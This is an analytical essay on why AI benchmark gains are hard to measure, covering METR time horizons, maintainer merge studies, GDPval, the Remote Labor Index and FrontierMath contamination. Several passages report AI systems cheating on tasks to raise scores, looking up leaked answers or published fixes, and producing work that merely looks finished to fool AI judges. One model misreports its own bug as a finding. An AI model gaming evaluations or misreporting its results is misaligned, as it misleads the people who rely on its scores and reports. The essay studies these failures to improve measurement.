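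Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). If Fithian is right, the step from GPT-4 to o1 was smaller than the tenfold gain suggests, because most of it fell in the easy range. The step from o1 to Opus 4.6 took less time and was almost entirely outside that range. His correction therefore makes the recent speed-up look larger, but this result depends on the horizon of Opus 4.6, one of the least certain numbers in the series.

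### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, who works at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

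In January, METR (2026) reported that it had raised the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and had changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or obvious ways to cheat. A month later, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, said she had forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought that forecast much too low, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

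Small statistical choices have large effects on time horizons near the upper limit of what the task suite can measure. On 3 March METR removed a penalty on β that it had mistakenly included in its fitting procedure, which had made every curve slightly too shallow. This cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and lowered Opus 4.6's from about 14.5 hours to 12.

METR then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results, with the following effects on Opus 4.6.

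| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

When METR credits the model with more successes, its horizon falls by three hours, a strange result that comes from the shape of the fitted curve. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve reaches 50% later, and with no tasks longer than 30 hours, there is little data at that end to correct it. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 1 hour and 10 minutes, a tenfold gap from its 50% horizon, compared with a fivefold gap in 2025. These failures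 probably explain part of that gap.

The adjustment for errors in the human times addresses a form of regressional Goodhart. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizon of any model that solves them. METR is very uncertain how much the adjustment should reduce the horizon and could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

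The private-task figure is lower mostly because it leaves out a few public RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimization problems, in which case the lower figure understates its ability. Even so, it is a problem that five tasks can influence the result so much.

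Almost all the alternatives in the table lower the estimate, but counting failed human attempts raises it. Opus 4.6's time horizon was probably between several hours and a few days of work, and longer than those of earlier models.

By May the suite could no longer give even a rough figure for the best model. METR reported the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and added a notice to its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This lower bound shows that progress had not stopped, but not whether it was speeding up, since horizons of 17 hours and 100 hours would both be consistent with it.

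### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating makes the problem worse. METR searches its records, automatically and by hand, for attempts that raised the score in ways the task didn't intend, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR changes any scores. How METR scores these attempts matters little when there are few of them, but in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating.

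Counting a cheating attempt as a failure gives the lowest success rate, counting it as a success gives the highest, and leaving it out gives a rate in between. None of these is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating, as Claude often did when Anthropic reran web-search questions without the leaked answers. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Leaving it out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved, and it may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck.

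The two higher figures are also far outside the range of the tasks. They can be so far apart because, when the curve is shallow, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. Suppose the curve is as shallow as that of Opus 4.6, with β at about 0.6. A model that succeeds on 36% of thirty-hour tasks would then have a horizon of about 11 hours. At 62% the horizon would be 68 hours, and at 79% it would be 273. If the suite had ten tasks of that length, a difference of fewer than two successes could raise the horizon from 68 hours to 273.

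METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and this seems right. The lowest, 11.3 hours, lies within the range of the suite, but relying on it would not be cautious when judging whether a model is dangerous, because a low estimate could understate the danger.

### The update of November 2026

METR released a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially,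 but models remain weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

In one of the new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they are well placed to recognise a good one. They may also have high standards, so it would help to know how many designs by human researchers they would have called useful. Even so, these results fit Kwa's concern about training, since developers can train models on automatically marked coding problems much more easily than on choosing a research question.

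Longer tasks should delay saturation, but they are expensive, and few people can spend several weeks on a timed test. METR will therefore have to estimate more of the human completion times, and such estimates were already the weakest part of the old suite.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside AI companies to calculate that models complete real research tasks with 80% success only up to about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons he extrapolates from METR's data and Epoch AI's combined index are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, although he does not think it explains everything.

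He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts based on the METR plot predict. Figures that OpenAI published in November help explain this. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these two ranges, using the middle of each on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

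Two ranges are not much data for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well below the shortest task in either. But the calculation suggests that Naam and the defenders of METR's trend may both be right about different parts of the curve. Agents at OpenAI are completing much longer tasks than they were in the spring, but they still often fail on short ones. The growth in the 50% horizon helps people who can check the result and try again much more than people who need the work to be right the first time.

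## From passing tests to doing real work

A model can solve a benchmark's tasks honestly and under fair conditions but still be of limited use at work if the tasks leave out much of what the work involves. The fourth premise is that the tasks represent the work. For coding benchmarks, researchers can test this premise by asking the people who accept or reject code in real projects.

### What maintainers would merge

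In a real project, a maintainer reads each patch and decides whether to merge it into the project's code. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers disagree with the test results in SWE-bench Verified.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. Four of the models were Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the fifth was GPT-5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

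The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. Projects normally require tests, but METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones because nobody had told the models to write any.

Maintainers often disagree about code, so METR also tested how strict these reviewers were by giving them 47 of the original human fixes, picked at random. The projects had merged all of them, but the reviewers would have merged only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%, or half as good as the original programmers.

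On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below the test score (standard error 2.7). The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, while the maintainers would have merged patches on a little over a fifth of them, or about a third after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The baseline is the weakest part of this calculation. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. A gap remains across this range, but it could be anywhere from about 17 to 30 points. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse.

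METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported fault. The tests seem to have rarely rejected a valid fix. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid fix for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI found unfair tests in many of the tasks that models fail, but a patch rejected by an unfair test can still be wrong.

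METR objects to reading a benchmark score of 60% as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real issues, but it still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. It does not claim that models are unable to write code that maintainers would accept, since better prompting and elicitation could probably fix many of the remaining problems. It also does not compare models with people under equal conditions, because the models had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch.

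### Whether merge rates are improving

METR also fitted a straight line to each measure against the models' release dates. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5, this could be chance. When METR included only the four models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's tasks, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. METR treats this as weak evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly than test scores.

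Some readers went much further than the study, arguing that merge rates had not risen since early 2025 and that language models had therefore not become better programmers for over a year. As a check, they predicted each model's merge rate from those of the other models, and a flat line predicted better than a rising one.

However, the check also favored a flat line over the whole period, which includes the large increase METR found from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A method that misses this increase could easily miss smaller ones. Each model attempted only 95 tasks, so the standard error of its adjusted merge rate is about six points. Other readers objected that the sample mixes mid-range models with flagships and stops just before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers found noticeably better.

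A yes-or-no decision also hides some kinds of progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but the main fault in many patches shifted from failing the tests to poor code quality. A maintainer can ask for tidier code in one comment, while a patch that doesn't work may have to be rewritten from scratch. The study is good evidence that scores overstated how much mergeable code models wrote in 2024 and 2025, but it is weak evidence of how fast models improve, and it includes none of the models released in 2026.

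### Benchmarks made from paid work

Another way to test the fourth premise is to build a benchmark from work that people have been paid to do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *GDPval*, starting from the US economy instead of from GitHub. They took the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of gross domestic product and chose the occupations within them that earn the most in total and are done mainly on computers. Experienced professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work.

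Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, instead built the *Remote Labor Index* from finished projects. They bought past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, along with the client's brief and the files needed to do the job. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, videos and data analysis.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
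| Range of work | 44 occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours (median 11.5) |
| What the judges decide | Whether an expert prefers the model's work, the human's, or neither | Whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the human's |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

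GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both came out in autumn 2025, and their first results seem to contradict each other. In GDPval, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. In December OpenAI reported a GDPval score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, but that model completed 2.5% of projects at best in the Remote Labor Index.

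Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web, which language models do well. The projects in their own benchmark are longer and often require professional design software. The standards also differ. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the tidier one even if neither is ready to send, while a freelancer's client needs the whole job done.

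Judges also agree less often in GDPval (71% of the time for two human experts) than in the Remote Labor Index (above 94%). High agreement is easy to reach in the Remote Labor Index because nearly all the work fails, and reviewers who rejected every project without looking would agree 100% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues tried to hide who had made each deliverable, but the models' habits may have revealed it. Grok, for instance, sometimes referred to itself by name. The researchers also found signs of weak elicitation, such as stray black squares in over half of GPT-5's PDF files. A general prompt telling the model to check its work removed the squares and, with some other changes to the set-up, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points.

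### Recent scores on the Remote Labor Index

By July 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. That is 38 projects for Fable 5 and 20 for Opus 4.8, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of projects. Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

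Some of the rise since launch comes from a better harness. In the original tests, described in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. Newer models had budgets of $50 ($150 for Fable 5) and up to 24 hours to work on a full desktop computer with over 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. These are reasonable ways to get a model's best work, but the leaderboard includes no older model tested in the new set-up, so nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the models.

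An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 also circulates. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before it could attempt the rest.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge that opens and inspects the files. It set the judge's threshold to match human reviewers' results on earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. On the newer models, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while human reviewers scored them at 6.25% and 8.33%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores were two to three times too high.

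In one project, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opens the 3D file can see the flaws, but an AI judge that struggles with design software may look only at the picture. Better models can therefore get higher scores from an AI judge by producing work that looks finished.

### What these benchmarks still leave out

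GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both exclude physical work and conversations with clients. GDPval also gives models all the context they need for each task. Patwardhan and colleagues note that in real life it often takes effort to work out what the task is, and when they gave models less context, performance fell. The Remote Labor Index omits work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that reviewers can't easily inspect in a browser, such as a website's server side.

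Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with AI being more useful in practice. But they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

Benchmark builders can use a language model to play the customers an agent serves, as τ-Bench does, but this adds a source of error. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a test in which agents' success rates on τ-Bench's retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately hard ones.

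Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, instead of using simulated clients. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI sets for its employees, but that staff would still have rejected or revised the models' work on every task.

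The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needs judgment. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Such a report might still earn points on a rubric for its code, charts and clear writing, although its main conclusion is wrong.

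### Developers using AI

A controlled experiment can measure usefulness more directly than a benchmark. In early 2025 METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

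The result surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. METR now thinks the gap between test scores and merge decisions makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a developer has to read and repair a patch that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge.

A follow-up with newer tools, which METR described in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR suspected that the real saving was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Field experiments also have validity problems,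 and this one becomes harder to run as the tools improve.

Time saved on a task may not lead to more finished software. A September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads.

These numbers can be consistent with one another. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, while planning, review and testing take as long as before. Releases would then come out only 1.3 times as often. Activity counts may also exaggerate the gain in speed, because a programmer with an AI assistant may make more small changes, or changes nobody needs. Downloads depend on whether users want more software, which coding benchmarks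 aren't designed to measure.

Research has a similar gap between doing the technical work and producing something experts accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that work was not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

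Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and researchers judging an attempt at their own question may favour their own approach. Still, the agents could not have looked up the answers, because the questions were unpublished, and the judges knew the subject well. Both attempts would have passed a benchmark that scored only whether the code ran.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Workplace experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers also look for signs of validity in the scores themselves. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests of different abilities. For example, two good reasoning tests should rank models in much the same order, and their rankings should agree with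 each other more than with the ranking from a test of factual knowledge.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their builders said they measured. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. They left eight benchmarks out of the main analysis because the models' scores were too close together or depended on answer formatting.

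Except for summarization, the capability benchmarks passed the convergent check but mostly failed the discriminant one. Results from reasoning tests agreed with each other, but often agreed just as well with results from knowledge tests.

The same pattern appeared in the answers to individual questions. Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would get a question right, using either one ability estimate for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate estimate for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a pair combined a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark, separate estimates improved the score by only 0.011, no more than for pairs said to measure the same capability.

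Safety benchmarks often failed the convergent check. Different tests of bias, or of whether a model refuses harmful requests, sometimes ranked models in unrelated or opposite orders. This may be because "bias" covers several things, and Desai and colleagues don't take the disagreement as proof that the tests are badly made.

BBQ, a test of social bias, is a clearer case of a benchmark that may not measure what it is meant to. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. This score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so readers could mistake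 better reasoning for less bias.

Benchmarks that use a language model to mark free-form answers also tended to agree with each other, whatever they tested. In an analysis that separated format from subject, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When a new model improves on several benchmarks with AI judges, part of the improvement may therefore be in writing answers that AI judges like.

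Strong agreement between two tests doesn't prove that they measure the same ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary and running speed would rise together, because older children do better at both. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general ability before looking for differences. They also tested only single-question benchmarks that a computer could score, so their results don't cover SWE-bench or GDPval.

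### Whether economic benchmarks measure something new

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) asked whether tests based on paid or practical work add anything to academic ones. It used results from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same harness. The main sample was 96 models and settings with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two versions of τ-Bench.

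Zhu first looked for groups of benchmarks whose scores vary together once their shared trend is removed. Nearly all the scores rose and fell together, and this common factor closely followed the models' release dates. Even after he adjusted for release date, the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate group, so they failed the test he had set in advance for a distinct ability.

As a second check, Zhu predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or a three-dimensional summary. The average explained 77% of the variation in those scores, and the three dimensions explained 81%. The gain was small but unlikely to be due to chance, although it disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. The extra dimensions also helped to predict the academic benchmarks, so they aren't specific to economic ability.

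For a buyer choosing between models, a GDPval score therefore adds little to what academic tests already show about which model is better. GDPval could still be a good test of work, because if stronger models are better at both exams and reports, valid tests of each would rank them in much the same order. This kind of analysis would miss the models' weak performance on the Remote Labor Index, because a test can rank models in the same order even if every model scores 50 points lower on it.

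Zhu also points out that his checks use only leaderboard data. They can't show whether any of the scores predict performance in a real job, which would be evidence of criterion validity. METR's maintainer study is closer to that kind of evidence because its outcome is a decision that real projects make.

Most benchmark builders don't compare their tests with more realistic settings. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, found that only 31.2% included such a comparison, and under 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, and practice may have improved since 2024, but the shortfall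 is too large for either caveat to change the conclusion.

### Overstated ability or delayed usefulness

The gap between scores and useful work has two plausible explanations. Benchmarks may overstate what models can do, so that a high-scoring model lacks skills people assume it has. Or benchmarks may measure ability fairly well, while usefulness depends on things outside the model, such as feedback from a reviewer, knowledge of the project and how a company organises its work.

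The second explanation fits much of the coding evidence. Models in METR's study received no comments and no second attempt, and some of their patches needed only style fixes. A person who had never worked on scikit-learn would probably also have patches sent back. The gap between coding activity and software releases suggests that other steps in producing software limit how quickly it is released. If so, the same models could become much more useful without scoring higher, as companies learn to give them context and review their work quickly.

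However, missing context can't explain the results of the Remote Labor Index. The freelancers who supplied the briefs and files had used them to complete the projects. The second agent gave the newer models feedback before they submitted anything, but even the best of them failed on 84% of the projects. When Scale AI analysed earlier failures, 45.6% involved poor or amateurish work and 35.7% involved incomplete deliverables. Astra's mistake in the pilot experiment at Epoch AI was also a failure of judgment, and it had caused the problem itself.

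The explanations are harder to separate when a model has to find the context for itself, as in the runs of SWE-Bench Pro without written requirements. A model that writes a correct patch in the wrong style lacks some engineering ability if that ability includes finding missing context, but if it means only solving the stated problem, the model has the ability and needs better instructions. A benchmark's builders have to choose one of these definitions before anyone can say whether a score overstates ability.

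METR suggests an experiment that could settle part of the question by comparing how long people and AI agents take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. If one round of comments brought most of the rejected patches up to standard, the models' ability would be close to what their test scores indicated. If the same faults kept coming back, or each correction caused a new one, the scores would have overstated the models' ability as well as their usefulness.

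Models may also become useful suddenly, after a long period in which scores rise but little else changes. If an output meets 65% of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix the rest, which can take as long as doing the whole job. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI has since partly automated chart-making in its daily work.

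## How to judge a reported benchmark gain

Companies rarely publish everything a reader would need to check a higher score, but a reader can turn each of the four premises into a question and look for a document with the answer. The questions below start with the easiest. A footnote may show whether two scores came from the same test, while finding out whether the tasks represent real work can take a field study.

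| Question | Where to look | What counts against the gain | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both scores come from the same test, run the same way? | Footnotes to the launch post, the system card, the benchmark's change log | Different tasks, harnesses or budgets, or no margin of error | Two standard errors, plus about 5 points for a new harness, or up to 25 if the old one held the model back |
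| Does the grader mark answers correctly? | An audit, the change log | Tests that accept incomplete answers | Up to the share of tasks with such tests |
| Did the model use the ability the authors meant to test? | The system card's section on contamination, sealed reruns, statements on funding and access | A lower score on held-out tasks or in a sealed harness | The size of the drop |
| Does evidence from outside the test agree? | Field studies, results on unsolved problems | Experts reject work that passes | None from the score, but a narrower claim |

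Overly strict tests are no reason to discount a reported gain, since they usually make it smaller. A company that publishes the best of many runs or variants inflates its score through luck, often by two to five points.

Two discounts on the same score can overlap. If a model passes a task with an unfair test by copying the published fix, that pass is both a grading problem and a retrieval problem. The correct total discount is somewhere between the larger of the two and their sum.

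### SWE-Bench Pro: 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI reports this rise on the 731 public tasks without naming the models or their harnesses. The starting score may be too low, because Deng and colleagues measured 41.8% for GPT-5 on the same tasks, and GPT-5 was already available when the benchmark came out. If 41.8% is a better estimate of what models could do then, the gain shrinks from 57 points to 38.5. Chance matters much less, since the standard error of the difference is about two points.

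OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken, but only 4.1% to 9.4% were broken mainly because weak tests let wrong answers through. That justifies subtracting up to nine points from a reported gain, and probably fewer, because the earlier model must have passed some of those tasks too.

Retrieval probably had a larger effect. In Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower without access to the published fixes. If the model that scored 80.3% looked up solutions as often, it would score about 66% without them. The gain from 41.8% would then be 24 points, less than half the gain OpenAI reported.

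Another comparison gives a similar result. CAIS, which also tried to seal off the published fixes, measured 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In its sealed harness, Cursor measured 73.0% for Opus 4.8, three versions later, a gain of about 22 points. The two teams used different harnesses, so the close agreement with the earlier comparison may be partly luck.

Nobody can calculate exactly how much of a gain would remain after subtracting every possible distortion, because the distortions can overlap. The rise from 41.8% to 80.3% is 281 extra passes. If the later model passed all 249 tasks that OpenAI's engineers rejected, and GPT-5 failed all of them, only 32 extra passes would be left. Subtracting another 103 for retrieval would make the later model worse than GPT-5, which is absurd. Many of the retrieved passes must have been on rejected tasks, but nobody has published how many.

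Calculating the real gain exactly would require both models' results from the same sealed harness on every sound task. OpenAI published how many tasks were broken but did not rescore the models without them. Even the list of broken tasks is uncertain, because the engineers' judgements matched the agents' fault categories in only 74% of cases. A real gain of 15 to 40 points seems a fair estimate.

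There is less evidence from real work. METR's maintainers reviewed patches from older models on a different benchmark, though the rising success rate of OpenAI's own research agents also suggests real progress. It is therefore reasonable to say models resolve many more GitHub issues than they did in autumn 2025, but the scores do not show that they are more than three times as good at software engineering.

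### FrontierMath Tier 4: about 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98% in its launch post. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

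The test conditions changed between the two scores. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens in November 2025 because they were increasingly running out. Technical errors also lowered some early scores. In July 2025, connection errors spoiled 8 of the 48 attempts by xAI's Grok 4, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong.

These changes explain little of the rise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% with the larger budget, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% in early 2026. On the corrected problems, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), four more than Fable 5. That lead could be due to chance, but the rise from 5% is too large for chance to explain.

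FrontierMath had many more errors than Epoch AI had believed. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that 2% of problems had known uncorrected errors, and it conservatively assumed 10%. The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

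If none of those 19 problems could be solved as originally written, the best model in July 2025 solved two or three of about 29 sound problems, or roughly 10%. Correcting for the errors would then reduce the gain of more than 90 points by about five points.

Lucky guesses are harder to rule out, because the grader checks only the final answer. A mathematician who contributed problems wrote in a comment on the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". Still, guessing is unlikely to explain 40 correct answers out of 41.

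### Who can see the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems, and later commissioned harder ones. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this, and Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it. According to an Epoch AI statement in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the two organisations have a verbal agreement that OpenAI will not train on the material.

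OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. This would justify a large discount if OpenAI's models did better on the problems it had, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI does not consider the difference statistically significant. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro had solved earlier were also in the held-out set.

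Astra solved at least 92% of the remaining held-out problems. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed came from the held-out set, 13 held-out problems remain. Astra missed only one problem in the whole tier, so it solved at least 12 of those 13. This assumes that OpenAI has not since gained access to them. Anthropic had no access to any of the private problems, and its Fable 5 still scored 88%.

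Models can also find shortcuts in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, as mathematicians do, so this is a weak reason to discount the score.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Success on a well-known contest is sometimes weak evidence of a capability gain. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI argues that the gold medals AI systems won at the International Mathematical Olympiad revealed little about progress, because the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Unsolved research problems are a better check, since no model can have memorized a complete solution.

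In August 2026 OpenAI announced AI results on ten open problems, with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original question, and that none of the ten results had been peer reviewed. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive had wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

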